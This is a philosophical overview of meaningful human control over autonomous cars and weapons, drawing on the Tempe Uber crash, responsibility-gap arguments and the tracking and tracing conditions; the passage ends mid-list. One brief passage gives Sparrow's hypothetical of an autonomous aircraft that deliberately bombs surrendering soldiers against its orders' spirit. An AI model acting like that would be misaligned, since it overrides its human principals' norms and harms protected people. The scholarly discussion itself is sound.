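# Meaningful human control over narrow autonomous systems, and the role of values and norms in it

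## What is meaningful human control?

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should keep the kind of control over an autonomous system that makes them morally responsible for what it does, whether or not they operate it directly. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and philosophers, engineers and lawyers now apply it to automated cars, surgical robots and other civilian machines. Most of these are narrow autonomous systems, which perform one bounded task, such as driving on mapped streets or looking for cancer cells in tissue samples, without a person directing each step.

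People can lack meaningful control of a car even when they are behind the wheel. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, but a trained operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the official account of the last seconds before the crash.

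The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded the history of her movement with each change, so it kept mispredicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path.

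The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when they watch a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two safety drivers to one, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, the television station ABC15 reported. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

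A supervisor was present and could probably have helped. It is much less clear how far she had the kind of control that would make her answerable for Herzberg's death, since nothing suggests that she took part in the decisions about how the system treated pedestrians outside crosswalks, the one-second delay in braking without a warning, or the removal of the second operator.

### In, on and out of the loop

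The usual vocabulary for human supervision comes from military robotics. Human Rights Watch (2012), in a report on "killer robots" written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much a person takes part. With a human *in* the loop, the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, the robot acts by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it acts without any human input. The Tempe operator was on the loop. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as one with the human out of it if supervision was very limited, a caution that matters for civilian machines too.

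Many writers use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who must approve a system's action or can stop it. Philosophers' objections to relying on such a person apply to both roles.

The same report uses roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines. An automatic robot, such as an arm that paints cars, runs through a fixed sequence or moves in a structured setting. An autonomous robot works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. A program still controls it, but its programmers cannot list in advance every situation it will meet.

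### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. Operators have this control over an ordinary machine because its manual specifies what it will do in normal use. They can predict the results of following the manual and take responsibility for them, just as a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. The manufacturer is responsible if the product doesn't behave as specified, for example if the candle explodes.

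Machines that keep learning in use disrupt this division of labour. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was. It uses these to steer, and eventually falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the fatal choice depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. The same difficulty arises when an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building strands an executive for half an hour. Adding a human check does not always help. For example, Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places without a senior pathologist, where requiring an expert to confirm every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. He concludes that society must either give up such machines,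 which he thinks unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

Matthias's argument works best against blaming someone for a machine's particular action. It is weaker against blaming someone for releasing the machine, and he concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The argument also fits the Tempe crash poorly. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to anything the car had taught itself on the road. People at Uber chose the one-second delay and switched off Volvo's braking, and the difficulty is dividing responsibility among many people, most of them far from the car.

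Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, arrived at a similar gap from the ethics of war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. Its orders were clear and it did not malfunction; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible. The more autonomous the machine, the less its choices belong to its designers. The officer who sent it would be answering for something he did not control, and the machine cannot carry the responsibility because nobody can punish it. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow adds that just war requires someone to be able to answer for each death, out of respect for the enemy and because grieving relatives are entitled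 to know who was responsible and why. He therefore holds that it would be wrong to deploy the aircraft.

Sparrow is writing about machines with something like their own beliefs, desires and values. He grants that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Matthias's worry about behaviour that nobody could predict is therefore more relevant to narrow systems than Sparrow's.

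Some philosophers deny that there are any such gaps. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does should be settled within the military chain of command. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, also rejects Sparrow's argument and maintains that these weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Herman Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, counts Köhler and colleagues, Simpson and Müller, and Tigard among the deniers, and notes a further dispute about whether gaps would be bad in themselves. He also observes that the case for meaningful human control still holds if the deniers are right, since the point of control would then be to make sure that the right person has it. That seems sound, and it describes the Tempe case better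 than the idea of a gap does.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British government policy. A minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet according to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Article 36 thought the minister's promise too vague to rule this out. It pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough control.

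Article 36 asked for human control over *individual attacks* to be meaningful, and listed some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the grounds for proposing a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), added that control has to amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

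The phrase "meaningful human control" became widespread before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. By 2016, the phrase had become part of the definition of the weapons to be banned. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a Human Rights Watch memorandum to delegates at the UN weapons convention, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

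Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argued that policy-makers and engineers could not derive rules or designs from the principle because they lacked a detailed account of what it meant. Their account, which draws on the philosophy of free will, requires that a system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who can answer for it. They meant it to cover civilian machines as well, particularly self-driving cars, and other writers have extended the idea to surgery.

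The civilian version of meaningful human control cannot rest on the positive action that Article 36 required for weapons. A person could, at least in principle, approve each attack, but a car corrects its speed and steering continually, and nobody could approve each correction.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. A person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. The Tempe operator could brake and steer, but she could not make the software allow for people who cross mid-block or warn her a second earlier. A person in the loop may also have too little information and too few options, as when their whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on.

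Even a person whose actions make a real difference may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Time pressure is the obvious cause. Human Rights Watch quotes Peter W. Singer, who writes about robotic warfare, on the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Singer says the operator has half a second to overrule the machine, and few people are willing to challenge what they take to be its better judgment. Human Rights Watch connects this reluctance with automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his problem for a while, but he expects the operator to become a handicap as the pace of battle increases.

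Veluwenkamp considers systems that only recommend a course of action and leave the decision to a person. If the design gives her too little information to judge whether a recommendation is correct, she cannot know when to intervene, however much time she has. It is then inappropriate to hold her responsible for intervening or failing to intervene.

The remaining reason is legal. Some forms of liability, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control over events, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government may want to hold someone accountable for a machine, but doing so is unfair if that person does not meet these conditions, and prosecutors will struggle to prove the case. The Tempe case shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone meets them. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have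 acted in time, which counts against seeing the operator as a mere scapegoat. But it also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that operators would stop paying attention. No jury weighed these findings, because the homicide charge ended in a plea.

### Reasons, values, norms and preferences

If a human's presence does not make control meaningful, what the system responds to may be part of what does. Writers on the subject refer to reasons, values, norms, intentions and plans, but do not always distinguish between them. The example of a car approaching a cyclist from behind on a narrow road shows how the main ones differ.

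A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The fact that overtaking now would leave the cyclist no room is a normative reason to wait, and it is also a *moral reason* because it concerns injury to another person. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acts, and it may be mistaken. A driver might pull out because she believes the cyclist is about to turn off, when he is going straight on. Veluwenkamp treats normative reasons as facts and motivating reasons as states of mind, which is why a person's motivating reasons may not match the normative reasons.

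A *value* is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as the cyclist's safety or the passenger's freedom to travel without long delays. A *norm* is a shared rule about what people may, must or must not do in a kind of situation, for example that drivers must leave a minimum gap when they overtake a bicycle.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. Behind a cyclist, a passenger who is late for a train may prefer squeezing past to waiting, while a nervous passenger would rather hang back, even though the situation and the rule are the same.

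## What must the system respond to?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the car behind the cyclist is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour varies with the relevant moral reasons, such as the lack of room to overtake safely, and with the facts those reasons depend on. They call this the tracking condition, and they built it from two theories that were not about machines, one of moral responsibility and one of knowledge.

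### Guidance control

The theory of responsibility comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates the kind of control they had in mind with two cars. He steers the first car to the right and could have steered it left. He steers the second car to the right in the same way but, unknown to him, its steering has a fault that would have sent it right even if he had tried to turn left. He could not have made the second car go anywhere else, but he still guided it. Someone who jerked the wheel during a seizure would not have been guiding the car. Fischer calls this *guidance control* and argues that it is the kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

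Guidance control depends on how an action came about, so responsibility based on it does not require the power to change the outcome at the last moment. This matters for autonomous machines because otherwise only someone in a position to override the machine could be responsible for what it does.

A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way the action came about, such as ordinary practical reasoning. The ownership requirement rules out cases like brainwashing, and its counterpart for machines is the tracing condition. To check whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed, imagine different reasons and ask whether the person would have acted differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who could safely rescue someone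 in the street. He accepts that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes this extremely difficult, which counts as an excuse.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain that Fischer and Ravizza set a much higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. To meet the standard for recognition, the person would have to see a sufficient reason to do otherwise in a range of possible situations, and these must form an understandable pattern. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 and would recognise that $5 million was too much to pay. If she would not recognise the same about $6 million, something is wrong with the way she decides, and we should doubt that she is responsible for buying the ticket. To meet the standard for acting on reasons, the person only needs to see a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it in one possible situation.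 Fischer and Ravizza defend this lower standard by claiming that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all of them.

Many commentators reject that claim about people, and it is even harder to believe about software. A programmer can make a car brake promptly for red lights and slowly for everything else. We can infer little from a machine's correct action in one situation about how it will act in the next, so an account of control over machines needs a higher standard here than Fischer and Ravizza set for people.

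### From a mind to people plus machines

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of mechanisms inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea by borrowing from philosophers, such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that human thinking can extend beyond the brain to the body and its tools. An autonomous system can then be part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, so the whole arrangement of operators, machine and interfaces has to respond to reasons.

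The extension seems to require only that people act *through* the car, and probably not the stronger claim that a driver's mind extends into it. But it does depend on the theory of responsibility it starts from. Some philosophers think people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape ordinary causes. On that view, one might conclude that human responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over a decision. Fischer and Ravizza's theory doesn't imply this, because on their theory responsibility depends only on whether the mechanism is of the right kind, whatever its causes.

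Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, define the system still more broadly. Their "driving system" includes the drivers, the vehicles, the roads and signs, and the legal and political institutions around them. They contrast this with the psychologist John Michon's model, popular in traffic engineering, in which a driver plans the trip, chooses manoeuvres and operates the controls. On that model, a passenger might count as in control just because the car is going where she told it to, and software might count as in control of the steering. The tracking condition is harder to meet because the system has to follow the relevant reasons, which must be human ones. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on developing AI systems, likewise applies the condition to a "human-AI system" and not to the software alone.

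### Tracking the facts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain what "responding" means using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and leave the room to make coffee. When you come back, Federer is serving for the match, so you switch off the television and conclude that he has won. He does win. But it had started raining while you were in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players. You were right, but you would have believed the same thing if Federer had gone on to lose.

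Nozick's solution is that a belief must vary with the fact it is about. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, gives the version he settled on, which concerns a person who uses some method to find out whether a proposition *p* is true. In addition to *p* being true and the person believing it, two conditionals must hold:

1. If *p* were false and the person used the method, the method would not lead them to believe *p*.
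2. If *p* were true and the person used the method, the method would lead them to believe *p*.

These are *subjunctive* conditionals, which concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. To assess the first, we consider situations where *p* is false but that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. To assess the second, we consider situations where *p* is still true but some minor details are different.

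Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a military system for finding out whether children are present at a target. The system should report children if there were any, and should not report any if there were none. A detector that always reports children meets the first requirement, and one that never reports them meets the second, but only a detector whose output depends on whether children are present meets both. A good record doesn't establish this dependence, because a detector that always reports "no children" would have a perfect record over an empty desert.

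Another of Nozick's examples shows why the reference to a method is needed. A grandmother sees her grandson running around and believes that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. Yet she clearly knows that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick gets this result by holding fixed her method, which is looking at the boy.

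Barrington objects that Nozick has no principled way to say what counts as the same method. The grandmother's method could be looking at her grandson, looking at things about twenty feet away, or just eyesight. An engineer could likewise describe a detector as "this camera", "this camera in daylight" or "this camera in daylight when nobody is crouching", and it might count as tracking children under the third description but not the first. I doubt that philosophy can settle which description is right, but a claim that a detector tracks the presence of children means little until someone states the conditions in which it should.

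Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that systems based on probabilities can satisfy the condition without being perfectly reliable. They say that in practice we may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

### Tracking the reasons as well

A weapon could detect every child near a target and fire anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require *dual tracking*. The system must give its users accurate beliefs about the relevant facts, and it must also follow their moral reasons and put them into effect. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who could in principle be legitimate targets, the moral reasons change, and the system's behaviour should be able to change with them.

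A system can fail at either task. The Tempe car failed at the first when its software kept mispredicting Elaine Herzberg's path. Whether it also failed at the second is harder to judge. Uber delayed the braking for safety, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, but the delay also applied when the alarm was genuine. Whether this was a failure to track moral reasons depends on how much weight each danger deserved, which cannot be determined from sensor data.

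Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails to track to a person acting under a potent drug or a phobia. The person's mind causes the behaviour but does not rationally control it. Their full condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A car that happens to respond well therefore does not meet the condition if nobody can show that it does.

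### Wolves, huskies and snow

High accuracy does not show that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background.

Its accuracy could be misleading. In an invented test, 95 of 100 wolves and 5 of 100 huskies are photographed on snow. A program that answers "wolf" when it detects snow and "husky" otherwise gets 95 of each right, or 95% of the total. If the same animals were photographed with the backgrounds exchanged, so that 5 wolves and 95 huskies were on snow, the program would get only 5 of each right.

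| Backgrounds | Wolves on snow | Huskies on snow | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first photographed | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Unrelated to the animal | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Exchanged | 5 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 10 of 200 (5%) |

A program that tracked the animals would score about the same in all three rows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of Nozick's conditionals requires the program to answer "wolf" when shown a wolf, and not when shown a husky, across a great variety of settings, including snow and green vegetation. Testing the program on more photographs from the original collection would not reveal the problem, because they share the same coincidence between animal and background.

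They tell the story as though the flaw came to light after the program had learned its task. In the original experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) created the flaw on purpose to see whether people would notice it. They picked 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the resulting classifier labelled an image "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

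Their subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the same images with explanations of the individual predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

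The same paper contains better evidence that the problem arises without anyone planning it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a standard dataset that contains giveaways such as authors' names. It scored 94.0% on test posts from that dataset but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. A second version, trained without many of the giveaways, scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

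Researchers call this sort of error a shortcut. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, treats shortcuts as failures of tracking. Ratti's example is a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in the image by mistake. Ratti says shortcuts are hard to anticipate because people often cannot describe what a network relies on in meaningful human concepts. All of these examples concern the factual half of dual tracking. A diagnostic program without shortcuts could still fail the moral half, for example if it gave missed cancers and false alarms equal weight when doctors had good reason to give missed cancers more.

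### Whose reasons, which reasons and how much

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose, and they need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers, and suggest that an automated car should comply with all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not with a driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and pursue bad goals. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say that the framework still leaves open which reasons of which agents a system should track, and that the substance of meaningful control depends on the answer.

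The term "reason" is also broad. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that writers often use "moral reason" as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. Kozlovski defends this usage because what is relevant depends on the task, so a broad term keeps the framework usable for many kinds of system. For example, rain is a reason for a car to adjust its speed but is irrelevant to a career recommendation.

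Kozlovski takes tracking to mean that a system identifies the relevant reasons, weighs them against each other and acts on the result. This seems too demanding if the machine has to do it all alone. The designers of a narrow system can do much of the weighing in advance, for example by deciding how much room a car must leave when it passes a bicycle. The car then needs to detect bicycles and keep that distance. Because somebody has to do the weighing, two inspectors could agree on everything a car did and still disagree, on ethical grounds, about whether it tracked the relevant moral reasons.

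How responsive a system must be also depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a robot in healthcare should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking as a criterion for assessing how far a system is under meaningful human control. Ratti finds it unclear whether the 2018 account was meant to treat control as all-or-nothing, and his own version for science treats it as a matter of degree.

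I think responsiveness to reasons should be measured in degrees, but a single overall score can hide a serious blind spot. Todd and Tognazzini raise a version of this problem for Fischer and Ravizza, who say that recognition of reasons need not be perfect and that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgment. A man called Tony might see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, be unable to see this about yours. If he slaps you to amuse a friend, the theory seems to hold him responsible because he recognises reasons regularly in general, even though he could not recognise the one that mattered. If we say instead that this gap makes his whole way of deciding defective, we have to excuse him for slapping Jessica too, although he understands that it would hurt her.

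One repair they consider is to require that the person can recognise the reason actually present. A similar requirement seems right for machines. If 99 of every 100 pedestrians a car meets are at crosswalks, software with the same blind spot as Uber's could respond correctly to 99% of pedestrians but to none of those who cross mid-block, as Herzberg did. It would be odd to call such a car 99% under control as it approaches someone mid-block. Designers cannot know which reasons will be present on a given night, so they need to test the system in each important kind of situation separately or stop some of those situations from arising.

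### Changing the surroundings

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers can improve tracking by changing the environment as well as the machine. If a car cannot interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists, a city could give automated vehicles separate lanes away from both.

Separating the lanes can help meet the condition, even though the car is no better at responding to pedestrians and might still hit one who appeared in front of it. The car is only part of the system. The planners separated the lanes because pedestrians could be hurt, so the system as a whole responds to that reason through the layout of the road. In Nozick's terms, a good barrier also makes situations in which the car meets a pedestrian more remote from the actual one, and close situations count most in evaluating the conditionals.

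How remote they stay depends on people, since fences break and children climb them. It helps to ask what would happen if pedestrians began to use the lane. If somebody would notice and repair the barrier or withdraw the cars, the wider system is still tracking the reason for the barrier. If nobody would, the city is relying on a coincidence, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

Restricting where a machine operates works in the same way and can be much cheaper than rebuilding streets. Later writers use the term *moral operational design domain* for the stated conditions within which people may use a system, set by moral as well as technical limits. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), an automated system should ideally track the reasons that humans set while it is inside this domain, and control and responsibility should pass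 properly to people when it leaves. The domain of a car that cannot handle people crossing mid-block would exclude ordinary city streets, unless the car could alert a driver in time. The Tempe car did not alert its driver in time.

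## Who must be answerable, and must a person approve each action?

A car could respond to all the relevant moral reasons even though nobody understood how it did so or expected to answer for it. On the account given by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that car would meet the tracking condition and still not be under meaningful human control. They add a tracing condition, which requires the system's behaviour to lead back to at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy it. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things:

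1. what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
2. that other people may legitimately blame her for those effects, given her role.

Its model is Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement, which a person meets by taking responsibility for the way she decides. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she knows the result will be random, so she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for that result and that she cannot blame the coin.

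### From the crash back to an earlier choice

Philosophers of responsibility already used the word "tracing" for cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk when she crashes to be responsible for how she is driving. But she chose to drink, knowing that she would then drive and could cause a serious accident, so her responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

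The driver did not need to know whom she would hit, or where. This helps explain why Matthias's argument has less force against blaming people for releasing a learning machine. To be responsible through an earlier choice, a person only needs to foresee the kind of harm that might follow, and the makers of an automated car can certainly foresee that it might hit someone. Very general foresight is not enough, though. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program knows that all programs make mistakes, but this hardly makes her answerable for an error that no test had given her reason to expect.

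The drunk driver makes both the earlier choice and the later mistake, but autonomous systems usually involve several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with the collision-avoidance systems in modern aircraft, which make a plane swerve away from another that is dangerously close and coordinate the manoeuvre with the other plane. By default, the pilot defers to the system in a split-second emergency, but he can override it, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding hers. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that a pilot should check before he flies whether the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, or have someone else check. If he could have checked but did not, and the system then stops him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure.

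A pilot cannot check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them did the job badly, responsibility may trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that, because users ought to find out whether a system will let them meet their obligations, designers must not make this impossible or unduly difficult. For example, a driver cannot tell from the dashboard that her car's software will wait a second before braking in an emergency. If the manufacturer doesn't tell her, she has no way to find out, and the manufacturer should answer for the consequences.

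Designers also have to be realistic about what users will do. Assisted cruise control leaves some of the driving to a person, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to investigate whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice. If they are not, better training and licensing may be necessary. This duty seems heavier for consumer products than for aircraft, because pilots have had years of training, while someone who has just bought a car may have had only a short explanation from a salesperson.

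### When knowledge and responsibility are in different hands

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that nobody intends to misuse. Its programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for how anyone uses it, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do.

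Suppose the weapon cannot tell an ambulance from an armoured car in fog. The programmers know this and assume that no commander would launch it in fog. The commander does launch it in fog, which she would not have done if she had known. The tracing condition requires the same person to satisfy both of its parts. The programmers satisfy only the first part and the commander only the second, so nobody meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

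Tracing requires one person who is both informed and answerable, even though the programmers and the commander jointly know everything they need to, because it is meant to prevent harm as well as to identify someone to blame. A person who knows about the problem with fog and expects to answer for it has both the information and the motive to act before the launch. In the example, each group has only one of these and relies on the other group for the rest.

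The condition is less precise than the example suggests. It requires only that someone be "in the position to understand", and a programmer who could easily work out that people would blame her seems to be in that position, even if the thought has never occurred to her. So does a commander who skipped the training. On this reading, somebody does meet the condition, and the problem is negligence. There is a gap only if the phrase means something like "could realistically be expected to understand, given their training and the organisation they work in". This stricter reading fits the example better, but people will disagree about how to apply it.

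The condition is demanding for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. She would need to know its range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that place, and how much supervision the mission might require. She would also have to judge whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators were. She may be unable to assess all this even if official procedures require her to.

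In another respect the condition is too weak, because it doesn't require the person to have any power over the system. A test engineer who knows every flaw in a car and fully expects to be blamed for them would satisfy it, even if her managers ignored all her warnings. A company could also satisfy it by appointing someone to take the blame and briefing her thoroughly, without changing anything else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably reject both arrangements, since they say that tracing should ensure there are people capable of preventing bad outcomes. If so, the condition should also require that the person has the authority to change or stop the system.

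### A human decision for every attack

The tracing condition leaves open when the answerable person must act. The philosopher Peter Asaro gives the strictest answer. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012), he argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He thinks the person must have enough time to deliberate, be suitably trained and well informed, and be accountable for the decision, according to a passage quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023).

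One reason to accept this is that the facts can change until the last moment, and a person who decides just before the attack has the latest information. Another is that a person ought to make the decision to kill someone. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, cite an argument of this kind from Sparrow, separate from his argument about responsibility. He says that when a machine decides to attack, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful to the target. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that autonomous killing also dehumanises those who carry it out, partly by making killing routine. Routine could be a problem for Asaro's proposal too, since an officer who has to approve dozens of attacks a day may stop deliberating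 about them.

A person cannot always approve each action, because there is sometimes no time to decide or no way to communicate the decision. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why armed forces want autonomous systems: the radio link may fail or the enemy may jam it, events may move too fast for an operator, and there may be too few operators to steer all the machines. Requiring human approval of every shot would make some missile defences useless.

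It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, points out that some weapons split into several warheads that hit different targets, and that whoever launches them cannot foresee the exact conditions when they separate. If each warhead counts as a separate attack, requiring direct control over individual attacks would rule out these weapons, even though they are not autonomous. Wood thinks such a requirement amounts to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. This matters to anyone who hopes to use the requirement to regulate autonomous machines, but it is a weak objection to Asaro, who openly wants a treaty against autonomous weapons.

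### Good planning and its limits

At the other extreme, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report Roorda's argument that no human needs to be involved at the moment of attack if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Roorda sees no gap in responsibility whether or not they follow it. Commanders who do will only use an autonomous weapon where it can behave as they intend, and a commander who uses one anywhere else is responsible because of that culpable decision.

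Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control something from a distance, and that a person's official role helps determine what she is answerable for. But they object to the assumption that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. Saxon's list shows that a commander might follow the procedure conscientiously and still misjudge the weapon.

She might also judge the weapon correctly and be wrong about the world. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a definition of a commander's control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which resembles Nozick's account of knowledge. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

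1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in all relevantly similar situations.

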